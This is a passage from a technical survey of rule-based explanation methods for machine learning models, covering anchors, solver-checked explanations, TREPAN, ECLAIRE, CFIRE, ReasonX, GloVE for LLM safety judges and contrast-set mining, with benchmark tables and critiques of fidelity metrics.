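| Income (12) | 5,579 | 80.5% | 2.8 | 4.2 | 3.9 |
| Lending Club (9) | 4,414 | 3.0% | 1.3 | 1.4 | 1.4 |
| Re-arrest (15) | 3,696 | 99.4% | 3.3 | 6.0 | 5.5 |
| Compas (11) | 778 | 84.4% | 2.2 | 4.4 | 3.6 |
| German (21) | 1,000 | 99.7% | 2.2 | 9.0 | 6.3 |

Rule length helps explain the failures. On the German data, a rule that holds everywhere needs more than six conditions on average, while the typical anchor had two. On the Lending Club data, one condition is usually enough to determine the model's answer, and sampling is very likely to find it. At most 1.7% of the anchors on any data set were valid but longer than necessary.

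LIME did better than anchors on four of the five data sets, with counterexamples for 61% to 94% of its explanations on those four. But LIME needs the number of features set in advance, and the team set it to the length of a proved explanation for the same input. Anchors were not given that length, and longer rules are more likely to hold.

### Why one counterexample is such a strict test

An anchor fails the solver's test if it has a single exception anywhere in the feature space, but it can meet a 95% precision threshold with many exceptions. Income anchors leave about nine of the 12 features free on average. If each of those nine had five possible values, the anchor would cover nearly two million combinations. If every combination counted equally, the anchor could be wrong about almost 98,000 of them and still have 95% precision.

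The counterexample test shows that exceptions exist but not how common they are, so every anchor tested on the income data could still meet its own threshold despite the 80.5% failure rate. That rate is also consistent with the results of Ribeiro and colleagues, whose anchors for boosted trees had an average precision of 96.2% on unseen cases from the same source.

The counting study measures how common counterexamples are, though for a different kind of model. The two studies rank the data sets differently. Anchors for the re-arrest data were more likely to have a counterexample than those for the income data, but their average gap in precision was smaller. Both results are possible because nearly every rule can have a counterexample even when most counterexamples are uncommon.

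### Counterexamples that could not exist

An obvious objection to both studies is that many of the counterexamples are impossible. The income data record marital status and family role as separate features, so a solver may reject an anchor because it fails for an unmarried husband, a case no bank or court will ever have to decide.

Wang, Khosravi and Van den Broeck (2021), in *Probabilistic Sufficient Explanations*, avoid impossible inputs by learning from data how the features occur together. They use a probabilistic circuit, a kind of statistical model that makes many probabilities easy to calculate exactly. They then ask how likely the classifier is to give the same answer when it sees the named features and the rest follow the learned distribution:

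SDP = P( f(X) = f(x) | X_S = x_S ).

This "same-decision probability" is the precision on matching rows, but computed over a learned distribution instead of a table, which may contain too few matches. In a test on 50 images of handwritten threes and fives, the anchors had a same-decision probability of 0.66, against a target of 0.95. A rule with no conditions would score about 0.5 if the two digits were equally common, so these anchors carried little information about how the classifier treats realistic digits. The test covers only one pair of digits, and its result depends on how well the circuit had learned the distribution of digit images. Still, it shows that odd inputs don't account for all of the anchors' failures.

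Yu, Ignatiev and colleagues (2022), in *Eliminating The Impossible, Whatever Remains Must Be True*, kept the solver but restricted the inputs it considers. Their program treats each feature in turn as the class to predict and searches for short if-then rules that have no exceptions in the training data, such as "if husband, then married" in the income data. With a limit of five conditions per rule, it found about 2,000 rules per data set on average. An anchor then counts as correct if it has no counterexample among the inputs that obey all of these rules.

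On the 100 loan applicants, this method would find the rule "if guarantor, then homeowner". That rule excludes tenants with guarantors, who are the only counterexamples to "if neither a homeowner nor on a high income, then refused", so that explanation becomes correct. "If homeowner, then approved" remains incorrect, because the bank refused two real homeowners.

The team tested three kinds of model on 62 data sets, made from 24 originals by dividing the numerical features into different numbers of bins. A decision list is a series of if-then rules that the model tries in order. The boosted trees were smaller than those used in 2019, with 25 trees per class.

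| Model | Anchors correct for all inputs | Anchors correct once the mined rules exclude some inputs |
|---|---|---|
| Decision list | 24.0% | 73.9% |
| Boosted trees | 13.9% | 73.0% |
| Binarized network | 6.6% | 70.1% |

About two thirds of the failures disappeared for each kind of model. The reply about impossible inputs is therefore largely right, and the 2019 failure rates alone overstate the problem. But more than a quarter of the anchors still had a counterexample consistent with every mined rule.

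SHAP, which uses game theory to give each feature a weight, did much better than anchors, with 92% to 95% of its explanations correct after the exclusions. But Yu and colleagues turned its weights into a rule by keeping every feature whose weight favoured the prediction, and a rule can easily be correct if it names most of the features. Most of the correct explanations from all the methods were far longer than they needed to be.

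The exclusions also shorten the rules that a solver can prove. For boosted trees, the average length of the shortest valid explanation fell from 5.0 to 2.8 conditions on the income data and from 6.0 to 4.0 on the re-arrest data.

But the mined rules have exceptions. They were about 99% accurate on average on held-out data, but there are many of them. If a new applicant has a 1% chance of breaking each of 2,000 rules, she will break 20 on average. A few unusual people may account for most of the violations, but they are real people, and the test doesn't count any anchor's mistakes about them. For the boosted trees, 13.9% is too harsh a figure and 73.0% may be too generous. The team's software can list the mined rules that a particular explanation depends on, so an expert could remove those that merely reflect who happened to be in the sample.

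### Anchors that contradict each other

Ribeiro and colleagues considered conflicts between anchors unlikely, but left the search for them to others. Siala, Planes and Marques-Silva searched for such conflicts in *On Trustworthy Rule-Based Models and Explanations* (2025). They reproduced the original experiments on three data sets with four kinds of model, and generated an anchor for every case in the validation sets. They used a solver to find pairs of anchors that had opposite predictions but could both be satisfied by the same input. They excluded only inputs that contradict themselves, such as one with a length both equal to 17 and greater than 30.

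Each entry gives the number of conflicting pairs and, in brackets, their share of all pairs with opposite predictions.

| Data | Boosted trees | Random forest | Logistic regression | Neural network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Re-arrest | 87 (0.31%) | 65 (0.25%) | 735 (7.81%) | 150 (0.52%) |
| Lending Club | 384 (2.47%) | 207 (1.18%) | 54 (9.38%) | 66 (1.07%) |
| Income | 3,195 (4.03%) | 2,534 (3.27%) | 2,788 (7.86%) | 3,212 (3.61%) |

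Conflicts occurred in all 12 cases. In every conflicting pair, at least one anchor has a counterexample. Finding these pairs requires only the anchors, not the model's weights or predictions. A consumer group that collected a bank's explanations from many customers could run this check without the bank's cooperation.

Siala and colleagues observe that more accurate models tend to have fewer conflicts, and suggest that anchor quality depends on model quality. The re-arrest and income data fit this pattern, but the Lending Club data do not. There the neural network had the lowest test accuracy of the four models and also the lowest share of conflicts, while logistic regression had nearly the highest accuracy and by far the highest share. The type of model may matter more than its accuracy. In a linear model, one strong feature can be enough for approval and another enough for refusal, and an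 applicant can have both.

Anchors can be unsound even when few pairs conflict, because two anchors can both be wrong about many inputs without ever applying to the same input. Even when many pairs conflict, few customers may receive contradictory explanations, because the solver needs only one possible input for each pair, and perhaps no real person resembles it.

### Newer models and newer rivals

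The models in the tests above take a fixed list of features as input. Bassan, Gur and colleagues (2025) tested anchors on long short-term memory networks, which take sequences, in *Self-Explaining Neural Networks for Business Process Monitoring*. The networks predicted the next step in a business process, such as what would happen to a loan application after the bank received a missing document. For the first 200 cases in each test set, the team ran the anchors algorithm for up to ten minutes per prediction. They then fixed the values in each anchor, drew the other values from a uniform distribution, and checked whether the prediction stayed the same.

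| Event log | Anchor found in time | Share of those found that were sufficient | Bassan and colleagues' method, best setting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software helpdesk | 95.3% | 16.5% | 73.7% |
| Dutch bank, loan applications | 25.6% | 16.2% | 63.5% |
| Volvo IT incidents | 4.3% | 52.2% | 60.6% |
| Dutch bank, loan offers | 100% | 8.8% | 80.8% |

Bassan and colleagues state that, on every log, fewer than 20% of anchors were sufficient. That is true only if searches that ran out of time count as failures. About half of the anchors the algorithm found for Volvo were sufficient, but too few searches finished for that figure to mean much. These anchors were also long, averaging between 14 and 127 feature values.

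The rival method's networks were trained to produce sufficient explanations, and its explanations always included the numbers that put events in order. Anchors could omit those numbers, and the test might then shuffle the events into a sequence that no real process could produce. Despite these two advantages over anchors, at least 19% of the rival method's explanations failed.

A comparison in *ReasonX* (2026) is consistent with this. Over 100 test cases, rules from a decision tree that imitated the model had higher precision and coverage than anchors, although the anchors were shorter. Raising the precision required of anchors reduced their coverage. But *ReasonX* gives no rule when its tree's confidence in a case is too low, while the anchors algorithm always returned one, so the *ReasonX* averages may exclude the hardest cases that the anchor averages include.

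### How the standard, the data and the model change the answer

Three studies tested anchors for boosted trees on the re-arrest data and reported very different figures. Ribeiro and colleagues found that anchors were correct for 94.8% of the unseen cases they covered. Ignatiev and colleagues found a counterexample for 99.4% of the anchors. Siala and colleagues found conflicts in 0.31% of the pairs with opposite predictions. The figures measure different things, so they would be compatible even if the studies had used identical trees, which they did not. The first figure is most useful to a loan officer who will see only ordinary cases, while someone who needs a rule without exceptions has to rely on the second.

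The data set matters just as much. With the same standard and kind of model, the share of anchors with a counterexample ranged from 3.0% for Lending Club to 99.7% for German credit. Good results on one data set are therefore weak evidence about another, especially if the model's decisions on the second depend on many features at once.

Across the 62 data sets of Yu and colleagues, anchors for decision lists were more than three times as likely to be correct for all inputs as anchors for binarized networks. Once the mined rules had excluded implausible inputs, the gap shrank to less than four percentage points. Most of the difference therefore came from how the models treat combinations of features that never appear in the training data.

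## Extracting a rule set that imitates the whole model

Anchors and proved rules each explain one decision. To learn how a model classifies cases in general, an analyst can extract a surrogate, usually a decision tree or a set of rules. *Efficient Decompositional Rule Extraction for Deep Neural Networks* (Espinosa Zarlenga, Shams and Jamnik, 2021) describes two main ways to do this. Pedagogical methods treat the model as a black box and fit rules to its predictions. Decompositional methods also use the activations inside a neural network and build the rules from its hidden layers.

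### TREPAN: growing a tree from queries

An ordinary tree learner runs short of data as the tree grows, because each question divides the training cases between two branches. Questions near the bottom may be based on only a handful of cases. Craven and Shavlik's *Extracting Tree-Structured Representations of Trained Networks* (1996) addresses this with TREPAN, an algorithm that queries the trained network for as many extra cases as it needs at any point in the tree.

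When TREPAN works on the branch of the loan tree for applicants without a guarantor, it invents applicants by fixing "no guarantor" and drawing a value for every other feature from that feature's own distribution in the training data. The network then classifies each invented applicant. In Craven and Shavlik's experiments, TREPAN used at least 1,000 cases, real and invented, to choose each question in the tree.

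TREPAN expands the most promising node first, which is the one with the highest value of

reach(n) × (1 − fidelity(n)),

where reach(n) is the share of inputs that arrive at node n and fidelity(n) is the tree's agreement with the network on them. A node that half of all inputs reach, with 90% fidelity, scores 0.05. One that 5% reach, with 60% fidelity, scores 0.02 and has to wait.

Each question can have the form "at least m of these n conditions hold". TREPAN starts with the best single condition and adds others for as long as they improve the split. A node becomes a leaf when the queries give enough confidence that nearly all the inputs reaching it belong to one class:

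P( p < 1 − ε ) < δ,

where p is the true share of the most common class. Craven and Shavlik set both ε and δ to 0.05, so a leaf comes with much the same promise as an anchor: 95% confidence in a precision of 95%, on the inputs that the algorithm draws. Growth also stops when the tree reaches a size limit, which they set at 15 internal nodes.

By querying the model on invented cases, TREPAN can find errors that the real data don't reveal. Suppose the loan model approves applicants who have a high income and no past default (I and N), or a guarantor (G). At the root, TREPAN has the 100 real applicants and invents 900 more. Its search starts from "guarantor" and ends at "at least two of: high income, no past default, guarantor". The model approves everyone who passes this test and refuses every real applicant who fails it, so a learner with only the 100 real cases would stop there, with a fidelity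 of 100% on those cases. But about 7% of the invented applicants have a guarantor, a low income and a past default, and the model approves them. TREPAN therefore adds a second question, "guarantor?", for those who fail the first. The finished tree agrees with the model on all 16 combinations of features, while the one-question tree is wrong on two.

Like overwriting, these draws ignore correlations between features. The bank has never had an applicant who was a tenant with a guarantor, but about 23% of the invented applicants fit that description, and TREPAN may query the model about them.

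Craven and Shavlik extracted trees from networks that had at most one hidden layer and were trained on four data sets. They measured accuracy and fidelity on held-out cases. Two of the tasks, promoters and protein coding, involve recognising stretches of DNA. The last column gives the total number of conditions across all the questions.

| Data | Network accuracy | Tree accuracy | Fidelity | Internal nodes | Conditions |
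|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heart disease | 84.5% | 81.8% | 94.1% | 11.8 | 20.8 |
| Promoters | 90.6% | 87.6% | 85.7% | 9.2 | 23.8 |
| Protein coding | 94.1% | 91.4% | 92.4% | 10.0 | 36.0 |
| Votes in Congress | 92.2% | 90.8% | 95.9% | 11.2 | 20.8 |

On the protein data, C4.5, a standard tree learner that never consulted the network, needed 155 internal nodes to reach a slightly lower accuracy of 90.3%. Comparing node counts slightly favors TREPAN, because each of its nodes can test several conditions at once. A TREPAN tree with ten internal nodes has 11 leaves but can represent more than 11 conjunctive rules, since a single test of the form "at least three of these six" stands for 20 different conjunctions.

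Later work also extracts trees by querying the model, but uses different statistics. *Interpreting Blackbox Models via Model Extraction* (2017) reports that its extracted trees, of size 31, had higher fidelity than rule lists and decision sets, which are also readable models. *Extracting PAC Decision Trees from Black Box Binary Classifiers* (2024) applies a similar algorithm, TREPAC, to classifiers built on the language model BERT. With enough queries and few enough errors on them, the tree's total error is below a chosen ε with probability above 1 − δ. This bound covers the whole tree, while TREPAN's test covers one leaf at a time. Both hold only for the distribution that generated the queries.

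### DeepRED and ECLAIRE: working through the hidden layers

TREPAN needs only a model's outputs. The decompositional methods also need its activations, so a bank could apply these methods to its own network but an outside critic could not. The hidden layers' activations are intermediate results that may make the network's decisions easier to put into rules.

Most early methods of this kind handled only one hidden layer. *DeepRED*, by Zilke, Loza Mencía and Janssen, handles several. It starts by fitting a decision tree that predicts the class from the activations of the last hidden layer. One path through the tree might give the rule "if unit 2 is above 0.6, unit 5 is below 0.1 and unit 7 is above 0.3, then approve". For each condition, DeepRED then fits rules that use the activations of the layer below to predict whether the condition holds. It repeats this until every condition refers to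 an input feature.

The number of rules grows very quickly when DeepRED merges the rules from different layers. Suppose that five rules, each with three conditions, replace each condition in the example. All three original conditions must hold, so the algorithm has to combine every rule for the first with every rule for the second and the third, which makes 5 × 5 × 5 = 125 rules with nine conditions each. One layer further down, each of those becomes 5⁹ rules, for a total of about 244 million before any simplification. Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues point out that both DeepRED and REM-D, a faster version of it, take exponential time.

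Their own method, ECLAIRE, avoids the multiplication by replacing whole rules instead of single conditions. For the example above, it labels every training input according to whether all three conditions hold, then fits one tree that predicts this label directly from the input features. If the tree has five paths that end in "yes", the original rule becomes five rules instead of 125. ECLAIRE does this for each hidden layer independently and pools the results, so the counts add up and never multiply. With d hidden layers, N training inputs and at most m units in a layer, the running time grows in proportion to

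d · N³ · m

when the trees come from the learner C5.0. Doubling the number of layers doubles the time, but doubling the training data multiplies it by eight, so the method is still expensive on large data sets.

Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues tested ECLAIRE on six tasks, including breast cancer prognosis and particle detection. They found its rule sets more accurate and easier to read than those of DeepRED and REM-D, with far less computation. The hidden layers influenced which rules the algorithm found, but the finished rules contain only input features and don't describe what any layer does. Both rounds of tree fitting are also approximate.

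### How fidelity scores mislead

Fidelity depends on which inputs the evaluator uses, as in the earlier example of the homeowner surrogate for the loan model. According to *Benchmarking and Survey of Explanation Methods for Black Box Models* (Bodria, Giannotti and colleagues, 2021), evaluators compare the surrogate with the model on the instances used to train the surrogate. A large enough tree can score 100% on this comparison by memorising those instances.

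Testing on held-out data, as Craven and Shavlik did, rules out memorising but not every error. The one-question loan tree would score 100% on new applicants from the same pool, because nobody in the pool has only a guarantor, but it scores 87.5% on the 16 combinations. The gap between the two kinds of score depends on the model and the surrogate. *From Counterfactuals to Trees* (2025), a study of how attackers can copy a model through queries, measured fidelity to random forests on uniformly drawn inputs and on test data, and found that the two scores were often close. Its attack recovered the forests' decision functions exactly, so both scores were 100%. A surrogate for a forest can therefore be exact if its size doesn't matter.

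Two classifiers that are both good at a task will also agree often without either imitating the other. If their errors were independent, their expected agreement on a two-class task would be

ab + (1 − a)(1 − b),

where a and b are their accuracies. For the networks and trees in Craven and Shavlik's experiments, this comes to 72% for heart disease, 81% for promoters, 87% for protein coding and 84% for votes. Against those figures, the 94.1% for heart disease is an impressive result and the 85.7% for promoters is hardly evidence of imitation at all. (Real classifiers tend to fail on the same difficult cases, which would raise the expected agreement further.)

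Imbalanced classes have a similar effect. *ReasonX* reports the fidelity of depth-three trees that imitate boosted trees on five data sets, four of them about credit. The last column below shows how much of the gap between the larger class's share and 100% each tree closes.

| Data | Share of larger class | Fidelity | Distance covered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Australian credit | 55.5% | 90.5% | 79% |
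| Give Me Some Credit | 93.3% | 98.3% | 75% |
| Adult income | 76.1% | 92.1% | 67% |
| Credit card default | 77.9% | 92.1% | 64% |
| South German credit | 70.0% | 76.7% | 22% |

After this correction, the tree with the highest fidelity is no longer the best, and the South German tree is only a little better than a constant answer. The correction may still overstate how well the trees imitate the models, because it uses the class shares in the true outcomes, and a model trained on imbalanced data often predicts the rare class less often than it occurs. If the Give Me Some Credit model predicted trouble for only 2% of borrowers, a rule that always predicts no trouble would have a fidelity of 98%, compared with 98.3% for the tree.

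This problem can be extreme for a surrogate fitted around a single case. On the South German credit dataset, *ReasonX* reports a fidelity of 95.2% for such local trees, compared with 76.7% for the global tree. But in 35% of the cases the local tree contained no rule for the opposite decision. *ReasonX* attributes such failures to neighbourhoods so narrow that they never cross the model's decision boundary. The model gives the same answer throughout such a neighbourhood, so a tree with a single leaf has perfect fidelity there.

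Every input reaches some leaf of a decision tree, but an input may satisfy none of the rules in a rule set. The fidelity score then depends on how the evaluator treats such inputs. ECLAIRE assigns them a default class. For the loan model, the rule "if guarantor, then approved" has a precision of 100% and covers 38 applicants. Adding "otherwise refused" makes it a complete surrogate with a fidelity of 85%, and most of that agreement comes from the default. Inputs that satisfy conflicting rules need a tie-break, such as ECLAIRE's majority vote, so the surrogate may not predict the class named in a rule that the input satisfies.

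An analyst can nearly always raise fidelity by allowing more rules. On the income data, the global trees in *ReasonX* had a fidelity of 92.1% at depth three, 94.0% at depth four and 94.8% at depth five. A tree of depth three has at most eight leaves and one of depth five at most 32, so the extra 2.7 points may require four times as many rules. A fidelity score means little without a rule count, and a useful report would also give the fidelity of always giving the same answer and the share of inputs that no rule covers.

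### CFIRE: from local explanations to rules for each class

CFIRE builds its rules from local explanations. Müller, Toborek and colleagues (2025) tested it on 700 neural networks. The method starts with a sample of inputs and handles one predicted class at a time. For each input in the class, a local explainer assigns weights to the features, and CFIRE keeps every feature with more than 1% of the total weight, which reduces the input to a short list of important features.

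CFIRE next finds sets of features that are important together in at least 1% of the lists. There can be exponentially many such sets, so CFIRE keeps only the closed ones. A set is closed if adding any other feature would reduce the number of lists that contain it. In an example with five features, six lists and a 50% threshold, 19 sets meet the threshold but only seven are closed, and those seven preserve all the information about which features occur together.

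For each closed set, CFIRE draws the smallest box around the corresponding inputs, using only the features in the set. If the box also contains inputs from other classes, a decision tree cuts it into smaller boxes. A greedy search then picks a few boxes that together cover the inputs in the class. Each box is a conjunctive rule whose intervals have both a lower and an upper bound, within the range of values in the sample. Anchors often have conditions such as "above 4", which extend the rule to untested values.

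The rules depend on the local explainer, so CFIRE runs separately with LIME, integrated gradients (which adds up the slope of the model's output along a path from a baseline input) and a version of SHAP. It keeps the rule set that agrees best with the model on the sample.

Müller and colleagues trained 50 similarly accurate networks on each of 14 data sets, because a method that works for one network may fail on another that is equally accurate. They compared CFIRE with anchors and, on the seven data sets with two classes, also with CEGA. CEGA mines frequent feature combinations, and its rules were limited to three conditions each. The anchors had a precision threshold of 0.9 and were selected in two ways. One version used at most as many anchors as CFIRE had rules, and the other added anchors until they could cover no more of the sample. The table shows averages over the 50 networks for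 six of the data sets. F1 combines precision with recall, so it falls when a method leaves inputs without a rule.

| Data | CFIRE precision | CFIRE F1 | CFIRE rules | Limited anchors F1 | Unlimited anchors F1 | Unlimited anchors rules | CEGA F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blood donation | 0.94 | 0.93 | 4.4 | 0.71 | 0.90 | 5.6 | 0.09 |
| Home credit | 0.89 | 0.86 | 14.0 | 0.56 | 0.89 | 68.5 | 0.20 |
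| Spam | 0.90 | 0.87 | 9.2 | 0.45 | 0.76 | 21.7 | 0.29 |
| Beans | 0.93 | 0.91 | 34.5 | 0.80 | 0.87 | 64.0 | – |
| Wine | 0.85 | 0.66 | 4.3 | 0.50 | 0.87 | 10.4 | – |
| Vehicles | 0.61 | 0.55 | 19.5 | 0.57 | 0.61 | 36.6 | – |

With equal numbers of rules, CFIRE had a higher F1 than anchors on 13 of the 14 data sets. Without a limit on the number of rules, anchors did better on eight, but on those they needed 1.8 to 4.9 times as many rules as CFIRE. The choice between the two therefore depends largely on how many rules are acceptable.

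Müller and colleagues also counted the networks for which a method failed, meaning that it left some class without a rule or did no better than chance. CFIRE failed for 13 of the 700 networks, limited anchors for 564 and unlimited anchors for 65. The 564 failures reflect the limit more than the anchors themselves, since a short selection can easily contain rules for only one class. But the test is also very easy to pass. CFIRE passed it for all 50 vehicle networks with an average precision of 0.61, and rules that are wrong about roughly two in five of the vehicles they cover explain a network poorly.

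CFIRE's cautious boxes limited its coverage on the wine data set, where precision was 0.85 but F1 only 0.66. The sample had just 36 inputs, so many new wines probably fell outside every box. Müller and colleagues acknowledge that coverage could improve on data sets with several classes, and they suggest generating extra inputs and querying the network about them, much as TREPAN does.

CFIRE took between 4 and 290 seconds per network, including all three explainers. On the spam data, with 57 features, it took 192 seconds on average, while computing an anchor for every input in the sample took more than two hours.

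CFIRE's rules depend on the local explanations. Used alone, the SHAP variant failed for 95 networks, LIME for 50 and integrated gradients for 26, so part of CFIRE's reliability comes from choosing among the three. Different explainers also led to different rules with nearly the same scores for the same network. Müller and colleagues checked that the final rules mostly use the features that the local explainer marked as important. This confirms that the merging step works, but if the explainer marked a feature that the network does not use, the rule will contain it too.

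### ReasonX: looking rules up in a surrogate tree

ReasonX uses a decision tree that an analyst has already trained to imitate the model, and treats each path through the tree as a set of linear constraints. A user can ask for the rule behind a decision, or for the nearest case with the opposite decision, subject to conditions such as "age must stay the same". The user can also leave some features unspecified. For example, if a tree classifies water as liquid when the room temperature and the heater's contribution add up to between 0 and 100 degrees, a user can enter a room temperature of −10 and learn that the heater must add between 10 and 110 degrees.

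The tool also reports the fidelity of each leaf. In a tree with an overall fidelity of 92.1%, one rule for high incomes reached 99.4%. This partly answers Rudin's objection that users can't tell which explanations are wrong, although a leaf's fidelity is still an average over everyone who reaches it.

The following comparison covers 100 people from the income data and a boosted-tree model. "Threshold" is the precision the user required of an anchor, or the confidence required of a leaf.

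| Method | Threshold | Cases answered | Conditions | Precision | Coverage | Seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anchors | 0.80 | 100% | 1.62 | 0.887 | 23.4% | 0.293 |
| Anchors | 0.95 | 100% | 2.66 | 0.930 | 17.4% | 0.303 |
| ReasonX, depth 3 | 0.80 | 81% | 2.98 | 0.964 | 60.7% | 0.015 |
| ReasonX, depth 3 | 0.95 | 70% | 2.97 | 0.979 | 69.4% | 0.009 |
| ReasonX, depth 5 | 0.80 | 92% | 4.17 | 0.967 | 51.1% | 0.016 |
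| ReasonX, depth 5 | 0.95 | 76% | 4.00 | 0.988 | 60.2% | 0.010 |

A stricter threshold makes the rules from anchors narrower, but it raises ReasonX's average coverage because ReasonX leaves uncertain cases unanswered. People in small, uncertain leaves drop out of the average, which leaves only those in large, safe ones. At a threshold of 0.95, the depth-three tree gives no answer for 30 of the 100 people.

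The anchors software calculates its precision figures by testing rules on altered inputs, so they may not be comparable with figures from a tree fitted to real cases. The times exclude training the surrogate tree. A bank that explains thousands of decisions would quickly make up the training time, since looking up a path is 20 to 30 times as fast as searching for an anchor. Building the tree may not be worthwhile for a handful of decisions.

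### GloVE: rules about concepts

Rules about words or pixels are of little use for explaining a large language model. If a model flags requests for weapons, a rule that lists "gun", "bomb" and "rifle" misses requests that use other words and wrongly matches a question about a gun in a film. A concept predicate such as "the text asks for a weapon" covers all the phrasings in terms that a reader would use.

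Gajcin, Miehling and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting LLM-as-a-Judge Policies via Verifiable Global Explanations*, extract rules of this kind from language models that judge whether a text is harmful. They first explain individual verdicts. A second language model proposes concepts in favour of each possible verdict, LIME finds the words that influenced the judge, and another prompt checks which concepts those words support. In one example, the judge wrongly flagged a cook's question about cutting the heads off fish. The explanation was that the text was harmful because of the beheading and distressing imagery, despite the culinary context.

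The global method, GloVE, then merges these explanations. It groups similar concepts, has a language model suggest labels for each group, and uses a separate program, FactReasoner, to pick the label that the most concepts in the group imply. This produces a list of rules such as "harmful if the text describes violence, despite a fictional setting". Applying a rule requires deciding whether each of its concepts is present in a new text.

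Gajcin and colleagues tested GloVE on two safety classifiers, Granite Guardian and LlamaGuard, and compared it with GELPE, an earlier method that fits a decision tree to influential words. The first four numeric columns show the share of texts on which the rules and the classifier agreed.

| Data | Granite: GloVE | Granite: GELPE | LlamaGuard: GloVE | LlamaGuard: GELPE | LlamaGuard F1: GloVE | LlamaGuard F1: GELPE |
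|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AgentHarm | 0.88 | 0.61 | 0.93 | 0.97 | 0.96 | 0.98 |
| BeaverTails | 0.71 | 0.71 | 0.73 | 0.73 | 0.70 | 0.16 |
| HarmBench | 0.98 | 0.34 | 0.97 | 0.99 | 0.98 | 0.99 |
| OpenAIMod | 0.83 | 0.71 | 0.57 | 0.68 | 0.67 | 0.28 |
| SafeRLHF | 0.84 | 0.56 | 0.70 | 0.61 | 0.73 | 0.75 |
| SimpleSafetyTests | 0.95 | 0.22 | 0.97 | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| XSTest | 0.74 | 0.52 | 0.60 | 0.63 | 0.66 | 0.08 |

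For Granite Guardian, GloVE's fidelity ranges from 0.71 on BeaverTails to 0.98 on HarmBench. HarmBench and SimpleSafetyTests consist of harmful requests, so a competent classifier flags nearly all of them, and the rule "always harmful" would score about as well as GloVE. BeaverTails and XSTest mix harmful and harmless texts, so they better test whether the rules capture the distinction the classifier draws. GloVE agreed with the two classifiers on 60% to 74% of the texts in these two datasets.

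The F1 scores show the opposite problem. On XSTest, GELPE agreed with LlamaGuard slightly more often than GloVE did, but its F1 was 0.08 because it almost never identified the texts in the class being scored. Without FactReasoner to check them, the rules agreed with LlamaGuard on 73% of OpenAIMod texts, against 56% for the full method, but had an F1 of zero. In most of the other comparisons, the check helped or made little difference. For Granite Guardian on AgentHarm, removing it lowered fidelity from 0.88 to 0.05.

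Concept predicates also add a source of error that rules about income or home ownership, which can be checked directly, don't have. Another model, the detector, has to predict whether a text "asks for a weapon", so the fidelity score measures the rule and the detector together. Suppose a rule describes a judge perfectly and 30% of texts contain its concept. If the detector misses 10% of those texts and wrongly flags 5% of the rest, the measured fidelity is 93.5% instead of 100%.

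The opposite error is harder to notice. The rule "harmful if the text contains dangerous content" could reach very high fidelity only because the detector makes the same judgment as the judge. A reader would then learn nothing from the rule about how the judge separates harmful texts from harmless ones. Checking for this requires reading the concepts, and ideally having people label some of the texts independently of the detector.

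The rules can also fail to reproduce the judge's weaknesses. When Gajcin and colleagues surrounded the OpenAIMod texts with unrelated material, Granite Guardian's accuracy fell by 29 percentage points, while the accuracy of the rules rose by four. They count this robustness as an advantage of GloVE. It would be an advantage in a safety filter, but an explanation of Granite Guardian should fail where Granite Guardian does. An auditor who relied on the rules would wrongly conclude that padding a harmful request doesn't fool the classifier.

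People who read the rules must judge for themselves whether a prompt meets the conditions. In a study with 18 of the researchers' colleagues, participants who saw GloVE's rules correctly predicted the judge's verdicts on XSTest prompts 60% of the time, compared with 58% for those who saw GELPE's word-based rules. The difference was not significant, and guessing between the two possible verdicts would be correct about 50% of the time. Gajcin and colleagues acknowledge that participants struggled to understand the explanations, though participants rated GloVE's as more useful than GELPE's.

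## Mining feature combinations that distinguish the predicted classes

A surrogate is meant to reproduce every decision a model makes. An analyst can also ask how the cases in one predicted class differ from those in another. Data miners have studied this kind of question since the 1990s for groups of people, such as those with doctorates and those with bachelor's degrees. To apply their methods to a model, the analyst puts the cases it approves in one group and the cases it refuses in the other.

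The search needs only a table of inputs and predictions, so it works on a log of past decisions even if nobody can query the model any more. But with a log alone, one cannot distinguish a feature that the model uses from one that only correlates with it.

### Contrast sets and the STUCCO algorithm

Stephen Bay and Michael Pazzani introduced contrast sets in 1999. A contrast set is a conjunction of feature values whose frequency differs substantially between groups. Its support in a group is the share of members who satisfy it. Lecture slides by Dwyer (2007), *Detecting Change in Categorical Data*, give an example from US census data. In that data, 2.7% of people with doctorates worked in sales, compared with 15.8% of those with bachelor's degrees, so "works in sales" is a contrast set for the two groups.

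A conjunction X has to meet two conditions to qualify. For at least one pair of groups, the difference must be statistically significant, and the largest difference between any two groups must reach a minimum δ that the analyst chooses:

P(X | G_i) ≠ P(X | G_j) for some i and j

max | support(X, G_i) − support(X, G_j) | ≥ δ.

The minimum matters because in a large enough table even a trivial difference is statistically significant.

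Bay and Pazzani's algorithm, STUCCO, searches one level at a time. It counts the support of every single condition in each group, then moves on to pairs, then to triples. In the loan example, 38 of the 53 approved applicants are homeowners (71.7%), compared with two of the 47 refused (4.3%). To test the difference, STUCCO compares each observed count O with the count E that it would expect if home ownership and the decision were unrelated:

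χ² = Σ (O − E)² / E.

The model approves 53% of all applicants, so among 40 homeowners the expected counts are 21.2 approved and 18.8 refused. The actual counts are 38 and 2. Adding the two terms for tenants gives a chi-square of about 47, above the 3.84 threshold for significance at the 5% level in a single test.

STUCCO runs many tests, though, and a thousand tests at the 5% level would produce about 50 false discoveries even if the groups did not differ at all. It therefore uses a stricter cut-off at each level l:

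α_l = min( α / (2^l · |C_l|), α_(l−1) ),

where α is the acceptable risk for the whole search and |C_l| is the number of candidates at that level. Four yes-or-no features give eight single conditions. With α at 0.05, the cut-off is 0.05/16, or about 0.003, and chi-square has to exceed roughly 8.7. With all 24 pairs as candidates at the next level, it has to exceed about 12. "High income and no past default" passes with 15.6.

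Azevedo objects in *Rules for Contrast Sets* that this formula counts only the candidates that STUCCO tests. Earlier filters have already selected those candidates as the most likely to pass, so the true risk of a false discovery can exceed α. Azevedo's method instead divides α by the number of possible rules at each level. It also tests each pair of groups separately, which matters for a model with more than two classes. On census data, STUCCO reported that the share of people working about 20 to 40 hours a week differed among holders of bachelor's, master's and doctoral degrees. Azevedo's method reported a difference only between holders of bachelor's and doctoral degrees.

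To save time, STUCCO stops adding conditions to a conjunction when no extension could qualify. Adding a condition never increases support, so if no group's support exceeds δ, no extension can produce a difference of δ. STUCCO also stops when the expected counts become too small for a reliable test, or when an upper bound on chi-square shows that no extension can reach the cut-off.

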